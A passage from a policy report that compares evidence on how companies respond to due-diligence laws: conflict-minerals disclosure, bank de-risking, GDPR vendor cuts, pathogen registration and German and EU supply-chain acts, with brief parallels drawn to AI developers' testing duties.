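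Moreau-Kastler attributes about a quarter of the 76% fall to this diversion, but a fifth is probably a safer estimate. The share comes from simulating world trade with and without the law, and it is less certain than the fall itself. If exports to ordinary destinations would have been 100 without the law, they fell to 23.5. In the simulation, 37% of what ordinary destinations would still have bought went to havens instead, so without diversion the figure would have been about 37. Diversion then accounts for 13.7 of the 76.5 points lost, or 18%. The paper gives 24% in most places and 21% in one.

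#### Does the fall show withdrawal?

Purchases fell across a whole class of countries and rival producers sold more, as we would expect if many buyers withdrew. Exports also fell in 2010 and 2011, before the SEC had published its rule and years before any company filed. Buyers could hardly have finished checking individual mines by then. Moreau-Kastler cites earlier research which found that some smelters and American companies stopped buying from the DRC altogether or told their suppliers to.

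Buyers could easily find tin and tungsten elsewhere. Before the law, the ten countries mined only 3.6% of the world's tin and 2.9% of its tungsten, but 35% of its tantalum. In the model of checking costs set out earlier, a buyer with a good alternative may withdraw even when checking is fairly cheap.

But the size of the fall is weak evidence on its own. Researchers cited by Moreau-Kastler found armed groups at 65% of mining sites in the two Kivu provinces of eastern DRC between 2013 and 2015. If every site had been the same size and buyers had checked each one perfectly, purchases from the Kivus would have fallen by 65% as well.

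The president of the DRC also banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. The ban probably explains some of the early drop, but not why exports to ordinary destinations remained well below the comparison level in 2016 and 2017.

Trade figures also count shipments between countries, so they don't show whether a manufacturer refused all Congolese tin or checked its smelters and dropped two bad ones. A few large smelters could have caused much of the fall while hundreds of manufacturers did nothing. Official statistics also miss smuggled metal, which distorts the totals.

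#### What compliance cost

Moreau-Kastler compared regulated companies with other listed companies in the same sectors. At regulated companies, administrative costs per dollar of sales rose by 4.2% and total sales fell by 3%. Costs rose more at companies with more suppliers and at those closer to the mines. Companies that did not have to file the longer report had no clear increase in costs, which is consistent with the law costing less for firms outside the region.

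*Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025), a policy note on the same research, puts the cost at 30,000 to 70,000 euros a year and calls it manageable. These amounts are doubtful, because the lower one assumes that regulated companies with average sales of about $7 billion spent an average of only about $1.1 million a year on administration. The underlying spending figure is probably in thousands of dollars, not dollars. The estimated increase would then be around $30 million per company, which is too much to be the cost of compliance alone. The percentages suggest that costs rose but are a poor guide to how much.

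Other estimates of the cost of compliance are more plausible. Before the rule took effect, the SEC expected each company to spend $429,000 to $657,000 to set up compliance and $34,000 to $101,000 a year after that. The letter from the House Financial Services Committee leaders cites total spending of $709 million. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, that is about $540,000 each, within the SEC's range for set-up costs.

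### What companies reported

Filings reflect individual companies' decisions more directly than trade figures do, but most contain little about where the metal came from. Jeff Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Utah, read filings by companies in the S&P 500 index and concluded in 2016 that they lacked the supply-chain information the law needed to work as intended. He blamed the law, the SEC's rules and the companies' efforts. Later studies that Moreau-Kastler reviews found that companies with stronger governance and companies in sectors under more public scrutiny filed better reports.

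The newest counts come from GAO, which examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. Its percentages have a margin of error of up to 10 points. Almost all the companies (97%) made the origin inquiry, with these results:

| Result of the first inquiry, 2023 | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Minerals may have come from the ten countries | 47% |
| Unable to determine | 33% |
| Minerals did not come from the ten countries | 15% |
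| All scrap or recycled | 1% |
| No clear answer | 4% |

About 94% of filers went on to conduct due diligence. Of these, 62% still could not determine where their minerals came from, and 33% concluded that the minerals may have come from the region. Only 15% could say whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. Seven of the 1,017 companies submitted an independent audit, and 114 cited the SEC guidance as their reason for not submitting one.

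These filings don't show a complete embargo, since far more than 15% of companies would have reported minerals from elsewhere if most had left the region and could prove it. That share has barely changed since 2015, while the share reporting that their minerals may have come from the region has grown. The growth may be partly due to better information about purchases that companies were already making, and partly due to companies returning to the region.

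The filings also do not show that verification succeeded. A company with a thousand suppliers, several steps away from a smelter, may have tried hard and failed, or may have only sent out a survey, and it can file the same sentence in either case. GAO found that 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers from suppliers. Suppliers often described everything they sold instead of the parts the company had bought.

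The number of companies filing fell every year, from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, before rising slightly in 2023. SEC officials cited mergers, companies leaving the stock market and changes in business practices. People in the industry told GAO that some companies no longer expected the SEC to enforce the rule. A company that skips its filing for that reason may still be buying minerals from the region.

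### Violence and livelihoods

The law was meant to reduce violence by cutting armed groups' income. Most studies of eastern DRC have found that it failed, and several found that it made matters worse.

Parker and Vadheim (2017) looked at the period before 2013 and found more looting and violence against civilians. They suggested that armed groups turned to robbery after losing income from mines. Battles also shifted toward gold-mining areas, probably because gold is easier to smuggle and much of it goes to jewelry markets that the American rule does not cover. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and violence against civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem (2023) estimated that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016.

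Using data from July 2004 to December 2022, GAO compared the eastern DRC territories most exposed to the law with less exposed ones and found no reduction in violence. In the average exposed territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43% to 95% higher than before the law. GAO found no such increase around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and no effect in neighboring countries. The SEC disputed some of these findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its results.

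*The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which Bok Baik and three co-authors summarize their own study, reaches the opposite conclusion. They divided Africa into about 10,000 areas and found that conflict in the affected countries' mining areas fell by about 15% after the disclosure rule. They found no sign that violence had moved to areas without mines.

Differences in method could produce much of this disagreement. GAO compared parts of eastern DRC with one another, while Baik and colleagues compared mining areas in all the affected countries with mining areas elsewhere in Africa. If conflict grew faster elsewhere in Africa for unrelated reasons, the affected countries would appear to improve. The starting dates also differ. GAO counted from the law's passage in July 2010, but the data behind the blog summary begin in 2010, so their "before" period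 falls largely after the law passed. If violence jumped in the first few years and then subsided, GAO's method would show a rise and the other method a fall.

Baik and colleagues' test would also miss some displacement. They looked for violence moving from mining areas to areas without mines, whereas the other studies found it moving from one kind of mine to another. The 2024 journal version of their study separates the two kinds, and its results are much closer to those of the other studies. According to GAO, it found that after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely around tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and more likely around gold sites.

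The agreement among the critical studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they use related methods on the same conflict, and GAO deliberately followed Parker and Vadheim's methods. GAO also counted the provinces under the 2010 mining ban among the most exposed territories, so its estimate may include harm that the ban caused. Still, the evidence that violence spread around gold mines is fairly strong, and there is no comparably strong evidence that the law brought peace.

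Miners also lost work. Bloem found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited between 2009 and 2017, and suggested that unemployed miners had more reason to join armed groups. A 2014 open letter from 70 researchers and observers made the same point. Moreau-Kastler estimates that the law cut prices at the mine by about 16%.

### The embargo argument and smelter audits

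Critics say the law amounted to an embargo. Leaders of the House Financial Services Committee argue that American firms left and China gained influence. They quote a Rwandan mining minister who told Congress in 2015 that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of "conflict-free", even for minerals with traceable origins. The National Association of Manufacturers, which had fought the rule in court, also says the rule discouraged American investment. Both groups cite the failure to reduce violence, which is a separate question from whether companies withdrew.

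The reply is that smelter audits and mine tagging gave buyers a way to return. The system uses a narrow point in the supply chain, where thousands of mines sell to a limited number of smelters and refiners that supply the world's manufacturers. A manufacturer surveys its suppliers, who ask their own suppliers, until somebody names the smelters. The manufacturer then checks whether each smelter is on a published list of facilities that have passed an audit of how they buy ore. The smelter can rely on tags that workers attach to bags of ore at approved mines, which record each bag's path to export.

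The 739 companies in Moreau-Kastler's data that named their suppliers listed an average of about 249 each. That makes roughly 184,000 pairs of company and supplier, but only 2,912 different suppliers, including gold refiners. One audit of each supplier could therefore replace about 63 separate checks. In the earlier model, sharing an audit among dozens of buyers lowers the cost of checking for all of them. AI is similarly concentrated, with thousands of products running on a few base models.

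GAO estimates that 79% of companies filing in 2023 used data from an audit program that verifies smelters case by case, though not mines. Before the law, the public knew of only about 180 smelters and refiners of the three metals. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin report that companies' early filings identified 1,041. The CLS Blue Sky Blog study of 4,068 filings found that the average share of conflict-free smelters in a company's supply chain rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. At least one company told the SEC that it had removed every smelter that did not meet the audit standard.

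A smelter can pass by buying no ore from Central Africa, so a higher pass rate does not prove that buyers returned there. The same study found that the share of companies with a policy of avoiding conflict minerals rose from 45% in 2014 to 64.5% in 2016. Such a policy could mean refusing ore only from mines linked to conflict or from the whole region.

The recovery in export tonnage by 2017 is better evidence for the reply, as is the growing share of companies reporting that their minerals may come from the region. Neither would have happened under a complete and lasting embargo. Yet the region's exports remained far below the level that Moreau-Kastler's comparison predicts, and some of the recovery went through havens. The audits may have helped reopen the market, but no study here compares smelters' purchases from the region before and after their first audit.

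Conditions at tagged mines improved in some respects. GAO cites a 2020 survey in which households in areas with tagging reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers but did not feel safer. The UN's expert group on the DRC found that armed groups had fewer chances to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten as tagging spread. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of sites for these three metals, compared with 55% of gold sites.

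Tags can also hide the origin of ore. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let traders tag ore from unapproved mines, some of them under armed occupation, as if it came from approved ones. According to the UN experts, by December 2023 due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and smugglers were taking ore to Rwanda. When buyers rely on a shared audit, its mistakes affect all of them. The audits may also omit information that a buyer needs for its filing, because smelters treat the countries they buy from as a trade secret. Some programs publish only a combined list of source countries for all their smelters.

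Some smelters have left the audit programs, arguing that the American rule doesn't cover many of their customers. One person in the industry told GAO that the companies it does cover may be applying less pressure than before.

Gold has benefited least. Tagging schemes cover little of it because it is valuable, portable and easy to melt. Exporting it legally is also expensive. The nongovernmental organization IMPACT put taxes, fees and transport at 12% to 19% of the value of gold from small Congolese mines, depending on the province. UN experts reported in 2019 that most of this gold left the country illegally, usually for Dubai.

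## Banks, websites and pathogen laboratories: before-and-after studies

Trade figures cannot show which buyers left Central Africa or whether they had checked anything first. Researchers studying banking, online advertising and microbiology had more detailed data from surveys, web browsers and published papers. These data covered individual banks, websites and scientists before and after a duty took effect or regulators began to enforce it.

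### Banks that cut off other banks

A bank in Bosnia has no account with most foreign banks, so it receives payments for local exporters through a correspondent bank, usually a large institution in a richer country that holds deposits and moves money across borders for it. Correspondents also issue letters of credit, which protect an exporter if the buyer doesn't pay. International standards on money laundering require correspondents to carry out due diligence on client banks and to identify everyone involved in a cross-border payment.

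Governments enforced these rules weakly until after the 2008 financial crisis. In June 2014, American authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the previous record was $1.9 billion. Correspondent banks soon began ending relationships around the world.

In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) measured what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost correspondent banks. They asked 23 local banks when this had happened, located the banks' branches, and compared exporters in affected towns with similar exporters in towns where no bank had yet lost a correspondent. Each pair of firms came from the same country and industry and had similar exports, assets and productivity beforehand. The matched sample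 contained 23,751 firms.

In the year a local bank lost a correspondent bank, firms in that town became 3.8 percentage points less likely to export. After two years, their export revenue was 53% lower than comparison firms'. They sold more at home, but not enough to make up the loss, and after four years they employed 11.8% fewer people.

The long-run effect on the chance of exporting is less certain. The 2023 version estimates a fall of 35.2 percentage points after four years. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), by two of the same researchers, describes a revised analysis that follows each firm's main bank instead of all the banks in its town. It found a fall of 5.2 points at first and 19.8 after four years, when export revenue was 57% lower. The 19.8 figure is more plausible, because a town-wide average includes firms whose own bank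 was unaffected and so should be smaller than the effect on direct clients. Small and young firms suffered most, and the version forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms closed.

Other causes could have hurt exporters at the same time, such as a local credit shortage or the strong dollar of late 2014. Borchert and colleagues adjusted for the capital and lending of local banks. Affected and unaffected firms had shown similar trends before the loss, although a second statistical method found small differences. In a broader comparison of 17 countries, export growth fell by 8 percentage points more where many correspondents had left than where few had, and the result held after an adjustment for the dollar.

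The harm to exporters is therefore well established, but it doesn't show whether correspondent banks had checked the banks they dropped. In 2019 the researchers surveyed 91 client banks in 28 economies about why correspondents had withdrawn. About 37% said the relationship brought in too little business to justify the extra due diligence, 32% blamed stricter enforcement, and only 3% named lower demand from their own customers. These answers suggest that correspondents withdrew because of cost. But the banks that lost the service had little reason to mention weaknesses in their own controls, and the study has no measure of each bank's money-laundering risk.

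Newer evidence comes closer to showing withdrawal from a whole class of banks. Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, found that in countries where sanctions expanded sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost connections to Western networks. They consider de-risking the likely reason. The banks turned to alternatives, particularly the Chinese yuan.

### Accounts near the Mexican border

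GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) surveyed 406 American banks, including all 115 that operate near the Mexican border, about these decisions from 2014 to 2016. A little under half responded. The survey did not cover an earlier period, so it can show banks' reasons but not how much their behavior changed.

An estimated 80% of border banks had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. This figure covers customers whom a bank had good reason to suspect, so it overstates de-risking. Another question asked why banks limited or refused whole types of business, such as money-transfer firms and foreign companies. About three-quarters of border banks did so. The reasons differ from those for closing an account:

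| Reason for closing an account | Share of border banks | Reason for limiting or refusing a type of business | Share of border banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank had reported suspicious activity | 93% | Outside the bank's risk tolerance | 88% |
| Customer did not answer the bank's questions adequately | 80% | Drew heavier regulatory oversight | 80% |
| Type of customer could harm the bank's reputation | 68% | Bank could not manage the risk | 69% |

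The same bank could therefore verify its existing customers case by case and turn away whole classes of new ones. Account closures were also rare, affecting less than 0.5% of accounts in 2016 at the very largest banks that gave figures.

But some of the apparent verification was superficial. Three of the 19 border banks that GAO interviewed generally closed an account automatically after a set number of suspicious-activity reports, between one and four. Other banks admitted filing reports to avoid criticism from examiners even when they saw nothing suspicious, much as the over-reporting model predicts. A customer could lose an account because of a report the bank filed only to protect itself.

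The interviews also include clear cases of banks avoiding or dropping customers. One bank stopped serving wholesalers who sold used clothing to Mexican buyers for cash, because it could not trace where the money came from. Another stayed out of a border town where it expected plenty of business because, its representative said, the penalties for any failings examiners found there could shut down the whole bank. A produce company whose bank closed its account needed almost seven months to open a new one.

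Bank branches closed too, but the link to money-laundering rules is weaker. Border counties that lost branches between 2013 and 2016 had about 600 suspicious-activity reports per billion dollars of deposits, compared with 60 in those that lost none. In GAO's national model, a county with 200 reports per billion dollars was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the next year than a county with none. But the most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural, which GAO thinks may reflect mobile banking. Six of ten border banks said compliance problems played no part in their decisions to close branches.

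### Why low-profit customers go first

Suppose a yearly review of a client bank costs $50,000 whatever the client's size. A correspondent bank that earns $400,000 a year from a large client keeps $350,000. It loses $10,000 on a small client that brings in $40,000, even if that client is honest. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fine like BNP's adds an expected cost of $8,900 to each relationship, about 2% of the income from the large client and 22% of the income from the small one. Larger clients send more payments to monitor, but the cost of checking probably grows more slowly than the income.

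The US Treasury reached a similar conclusion in its 2023 strategy on de-risking, and its *FACT SHEET* (2023) names profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions. According to Thomson Reuters, the strategy treats the cost of adequate due diligence as a key element and also lists reputational risk and unclear regulatory expectations. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, objected that the strategy played down the government's own role. Treasury's and Davis Polk's accounts overlap, because regulation sets much of the cost that makes a small customer unprofitable.

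They also depend on what counts as de-risking. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* notes that the law that ordered Treasury's strategy defines it as any bank dropping or refusing a customer instead of managing the risk. Treasury focused on indiscriminate decisions about broad categories of customers, which are closer to withdrawal. Under that narrower definition, a correspondent bank that reviews how much it earns from each client and drops the unprofitable ones may not be de-risking, even though it never checks whether any of them launders money.

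### What regulators tried

American regulators first told banks to assess customers individually and not reject whole categories. They issued a joint statement about money-transfer firms in 2005, and two of them repeated the advice in 2014 and 2015. Such guidance does not make checks cheaper or small customers more profitable. Banks also had reason to doubt the guidance. In 2015 a senior Treasury official acknowledged that banks saw a gap between the standards supervisors described and those they enforced.

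The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, tried to find out whether its examiners were causing banks to close customers' accounts. From January 2015, examiners had to document every case in which they recommended or required that a bank close an account, and a regional director had to approve the recommendation or requirement in writing. By December 2017, they had documented no cases. Yet one border bank told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it felt pressure to close accounts because of its examiners' concerns. Examiners may have stopped making such recommendations once they had to write them down, or banks may have inferred what examiners wanted from their questions.

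Later measures dealt with costs more directly. After GAO called for a review, regulators clarified in October 2018 that lower-risk banks could share compliance resources, and in 2019 and 2020 they emphasized that examinations should match each bank's risk. GAO then marked all four of its recommendations as implemented, based on the agencies' actions rather than on evidence that banks were reopening accounts. In May 2023, the U.S. Treasury (2023) was still warning that de-risking blocked humanitarian aid and the money migrants send home.

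### Websites and their technology vendors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, made websites responsible for the outside companies that process their visitors' data. A typical site relies on a dozen or more technology vendors, which sell advertising space, count visitors or host video. Many receive an identifier for each visitor, which the law treats as personal data. A site that asks for consent must list every third party that will process the data. Regulators can fine a firm up to 4% of its annual global revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

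A visitor's browser contacts each of a website's vendors directly, so a researcher can identify nearly all of them without the site's cooperation. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors of more than 27,000 popular sites this way throughout 2018, connecting as if from France. Enforcement of the GDPR began on 25 May that year.

One week after the GDPR deadline, websites had 15% fewer links to vendors, with the average site going from about 14 vendors to 12. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline, which makes the GDPR a much more likely cause than any gradual trend. Links to advertising vendors fell by 24%, and only vendors that help sites comply with privacy law gained customers.

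The market also became 17% more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. The study measures concentration by squaring each vendor's share of all links and adding the squares. In an invented example, 80 sites use one large vendor and 20 sites use each of four small vendors, so the large vendor has half of the 160 links and the index is 0.31. If the large vendor then loses 5% of its sites and the small ones each lose 25%, total links fall by 15% and the index rises to 0.36, an increase of about 16%.

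#### How long the fall lasted

By the end of 2018, vendor numbers and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, the category that regulators scrutinized most, sites still used 6% fewer vendors, and the market was 6.3% more concentrated. These later figures are less reliable than those for the first week. The GDPR applied so widely that Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, and sites had been adding vendors for years. If sites would have added another 5% in 2018 without the law, then a return to the earlier level would mean the law was still reducing vendor numbers by about 5%.

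Weak enforcement probably explains much of the recovery. European regulators criticized the industry but fined no company in it until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they did not have enough resources. Sites may have cut vendors in May because they feared immediate fines, then restored them when none came.

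Sites could also have restored vendors after checking them. Johnson and colleagues looked for one sign of this and found that sites added vendors after adopting privacy tools, such as software that asks for consent, but this accounted for less than 2% of the recovery. The study may have missed other checks, because a browser cannot detect a private audit or a new contract.

#### Why large vendors gained

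A site that wants to reduce its legal risk may keep a large vendor because its product is better. Large vendors can also spend more on lawyers and engineers to comply with the law, and users might be more willing to consent when they recognize a vendor's name. Name recognition seems to have mattered little, because the rise in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked for consent. The rise came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, especially from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

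However, a vendor's size is an imperfect guide to its compliance. French regulators later fined both companies over their own use of cookies, the small files that identify a visitor. Sites that favored the biggest vendors may have kept some with poor practices and dropped careful small ones. The study did not assess each vendor's privacy practices, so it does not show how often this happened.

Sites with only a few European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the law bases fines on global revenue. A firm with revenue of €1 billion, of which €50 million comes from Europe, risks a fine of up to €40 million, or 80% of its European revenue. A firm of the same size that earns everything in Europe risks at most 4%, so it has less reason to be cautious.

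Websites kept about 85% of their links to vendors and used vendor size as a shortcut in choosing which to drop. Most neither stopped using vendors altogether nor visibly checked each one.

Some app developers went further and left the market. Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to exit, and that the number of new apps halved afterwards. An app's maker is responsible for its own product as well as its suppliers, so removing the app is closer to an AI developer dropping a capability than to a website dropping a vendor. But we cannot tell from the exits alone which apps misused data and which were harmless but had makers who did not think a legal review was worth the cost.

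### Laboratories that hold dangerous microbes

The closest parallel to reporting a dangerous AI capability is the American duty to register dangerous microbes. In both cases, an organization must tell the authorities when it has something that could kill many people but is also useful for research. "Select agents" are the bacteria, viruses and toxins on a government list, such as anthrax and Ebola. As *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts, Congress first ordered such a list in 1996 and regulated transfers between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores in autumn 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act restricted who could have access to the agents. A 2002 law tightened oversight further and required every laboratory that possessed a listed agent to register.

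*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared published research on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. It used *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections that was not on the list of regulated pathogens, as a control.

The study found no general retreat from the field after 2002. The numbers of papers and authors rose, as did the rate at which new authors arrived. More organizations joined the field, and they collaborated more. Cooperation between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is surprising because the registration duty was aimed at laboratories that held such bacteria. Caution may have spread beyond the work that the rules covered. Authors also left the field more quickly than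 before, a change that did not appear in *Klebsiella* research.

The cost of each paper seemed to rise sharply:

| Papers per $1 million of funding | Before the laws | After the laws | Implied cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000, rising to $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000, rising to $167,000 |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* gives the anthrax figures, and Discover Magazine's *Study* gives the Ebola figures and reports no change for the comparison microbe. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, pointed to the records laboratories had to keep on how they transported, guarded and used each agent. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, an announcement from a partnership that includes the researchers' university, describes a two- to fivefold increase in cost.

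Rising funding could produce much the same result. Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* mentions that the government greatly expanded research on these agents at the same time. If funding for anthrax research had risen tenfold and the number of papers had only doubled, output would have dropped from 17 papers per million dollars to 3.4, almost exactly the observed fall, even with no extra paperwork. New money often pays for buildings, equipment and vaccine development before it produces papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* does not rule this out, because *Klebsiella* was not a target of the new biodefense spending. The paperwork was real, but the fivefold increase is only an upper limit on its effect.

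#### Destroyed collections

Counting papers would not reveal whether a laboratory had responded by destroying its microbes. In October 2001, after consulting the FBI, Iowa State University destroyed more than 100 vials of anthrax that its scientists had collected over some seventy years. Some scientists later said the vials could have helped investigators trace the spores in the anthrax letters.

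The university acted about two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law, so the registration duty cannot have been the direct cause. Fear of theft and the cost of guarding the vials are better explanations, perhaps along with an expectation of stricter rules. Mineral exports from Central Africa also began to fall before the detailed rule existed. A researcher who counts withdrawals only from the day a law takes effect will miss early ones like these and underestimate the total.

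These losses can outlast the rule that prompted them, because nobody can recreate a collection of old strains. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules' effects, cites a wider concern, raised by the scientists Casadevall and Relman, that the policies might hinder work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to biological threats.

The parallel with AI is weakest where developers deliberately avoid testing. A laboratory usually knows which pathogens it has and only has to declare them. An AI developer may not know whether a model can help with virology until it pays for a test, so, unlike most laboratories, it can choose not to find out.

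### What separates the three cases

| | Correspondent banks | Websites | Pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | High, and repeated for each client | Low to list vendors, higher to learn how they use data | High, with continuous records and security |
| Income at stake | Small for minor client banks | Large for advertising vendors | Research grants, which grew after 2001 |
| Penalty | Fines of up to $8.9 billion, actually imposed | Up to 4% of global revenue, but no fines in this industry until late 2020 | Possible prison for unregistered possession |
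| Clarity of the rule | Unclear how much checking was enough | Unclear in practice until regulators acted | A published list of agents |
| Main response | Withdrawal from less profitable clients | A short-lived cut, mostly in small vendors | Continued work, possibly at much higher cost |

Income, as well as cost, helps to explain who withdrew. Checks were expensive for both banks and laboratories, but most pathogen research continued because the government was paying for more of it. Correspondent banks had no such support for keeping small clients. Income also helps to explain why websites restored their vendors, since research cited by Johnson and colleagues found that advertising prices fall by about half without cookies.

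The size of the maximum fine mattered less than whether firms expected to pay one. Websites facing fines of up to 4% of revenue had mostly restored the vendors they dropped about seven months later, while banks kept withdrawing for years after BNP Paribas was fined. Fines under the state laws are too small to have the same effect on AI developers, so a large developer that withdraws from a profitable capability is more likely to be worried about lawsuits, its reputation or the danger itself.

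Clear rules probably make firms less likely to give up a regulated activity. A laboratory could look up whether it held a listed agent, but a bank could not be sure that any amount of checking would satisfy an examiner. But with only three sectors, which differ in several ways, nobody can isolate the effect of clarity.

A fixed list also has gaps. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select-agent rules now cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but they apply only to whole genomes, not to shorter dangerous sequences. The American AI laws are closer to the banking rules. Their open-ended approach to testing avoids these gaps, but a cautious developer can't be sure it has done enough.

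## European supply-chain laws: company surveys and trade data

Supply-chain laws in France, Germany and the EU go further than section 1502 of Dodd-Frank by requiring large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers and act on what they find, as well as disclose it. Researchers have asked hundreds of German firms how they responded, and customs records show what some firms bought.

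### The laws and how governments have weakened them

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to French companies with more than 5,000 employees and to companies based in France or abroad with more than 10,000, according to the University of Zurich's *Ethical Supply Chains*. Each company must carry out a due diligence plan that covers its subcontractors and suppliers.

The German Supply Chain Act took effect in January 2023 for firms with more than 3,000 employees, and a year later for those with more than 1,000. A firm must check its own operations and direct suppliers, but it must check indirect suppliers only when it has grounds for suspicion. Fines can reach 2% of turnover for the largest firms. The regulator is BAFA, the federal office that also handles export controls.

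In September 2025 the German government drafted a bill that would abolish the annual report, keep the duty to check suppliers and punish only serious breaches, according to the Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2026). Without waiting for parliament, the economics ministry told BAFA that same month to pursue only serious violations, and BAFA switched off its online reporting form in November, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). A ministry spokesperson quoted in taz's *Pflichten für Unternehmen* called the instruction a legitimate use of existing discretion. By August 2026 the Bundestag had still not passed the bill. ZDFheute's investigation *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* found that only 38 of the 101 posts in BAFA's responsible department were working on supply-chain control.

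German firms must still check their suppliers, but in practice they no longer have to report the results. The American AI laws, by contrast, require developers to report but let them choose the tests.

The EU's 2024 due diligence directive does not apply yet, but *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) has already narrowed it. The 2024 directive will now cover companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which must comply by July 2029 (European Parliament, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*). The original thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million (Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, *EU-Lieferkettengesetz*, 2025). The changes also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and left civil liability to national law. Germany's governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to copy the new thresholds,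 which would leave about 150 German companies covered (van Rinsum, *Reformpaket der Koalition*, 2026).

### Ending a relationship as a last resort

The German act requires a firm to end a supplier relationship only if the violation is very serious, the firm's plan to fix it has failed within the time allowed, and the firm has no milder means left. The firm can suspend business while it tries to fix the problem. The EU directive, as adopted in 2024, also made ending a relationship a last resort, and told companies to consider first whether leaving would do more harm than the abuse itself. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the duty to terminate and keeping only suspension. The French law has no specific rule on ending supplier relationships.

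These provisions limit when a firm *must* leave but do little to stop it from leaving earlier for commercial reasons. For example, a clothing company that moves its orders from Bangladesh to Portugal because Portuguese factories are cheaper to check can call this an ordinary purchasing decision.

### What firms told the surveys

The most detailed survey comes from the German Economic Institute, a research body financed by employers' associations and companies. In *Due Diligence*, Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan (2024) analyzed answers from 737 firms in industry and related services, collected about a year after the act took effect. About half the firms counted as affected, most of them indirectly, because they had to report to a customer or bought from a covered supplier.

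| What the firm had done | All firms | Affected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Used more suppliers or production in countries with high standards | 13% | 22% |
| Raised prices to cover the cost | 12% | 21% |
| Hired outside firms to help with implementation | 8% | 15% |
| Withdrew at least partly from weakly governed countries, or planned to | 7% | 12% |
| Stopped supplying companies covered by the law | 4% | 7% |
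| Moved production back to Germany at least partly, or planned to | 3% | 6% |
| Appointed extra staff for implementation | 3% | 5% |

The withdrawal figure combines actions with plans. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan conclude that one firm in 14 has already withdrawn, but the answer option was "Withdraw (partly) from countries with weak governance or plan this", so the true share could be much lower. The option also includes partial withdrawal, so a firm that drops one of ten factories in Pakistan could tick the same box as one that leaves the country.

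The survey's list of measures did not include checking individual suppliers or working with them to fix problems, so it measures withdrawal but not verification. The closest measures listed were extra staff and outside help, which a firm could use either to check factories or to send out forms.

The average also mostly reflects small companies. Only 86 of the 737 firms had 250 or more employees, and the law at that time covered firms with more than 3,000. When Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan weighted the answers by turnover, the share using outside firms rose from 8% to 21%. They report that a Federation of German Industries survey of directly covered firms found a withdrawal share similar to the 12% among affected firms.

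Among firms that counted as affected, 24% said they had taken no action because they were not affected. These firms may have misread the question or considered an occasional customer questionnaire too minor to count.

In a 2025 survey by the Stuttgart chamber of commerce (cited in Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 2025), 20% of indirectly affected firms said they had withdrawn from certain markets because of the law, and another 17% said they planned to. The survey at least distinguishes withdrawals from plans to withdraw, but it covers only one region, and "certain markets" could mean a single country.

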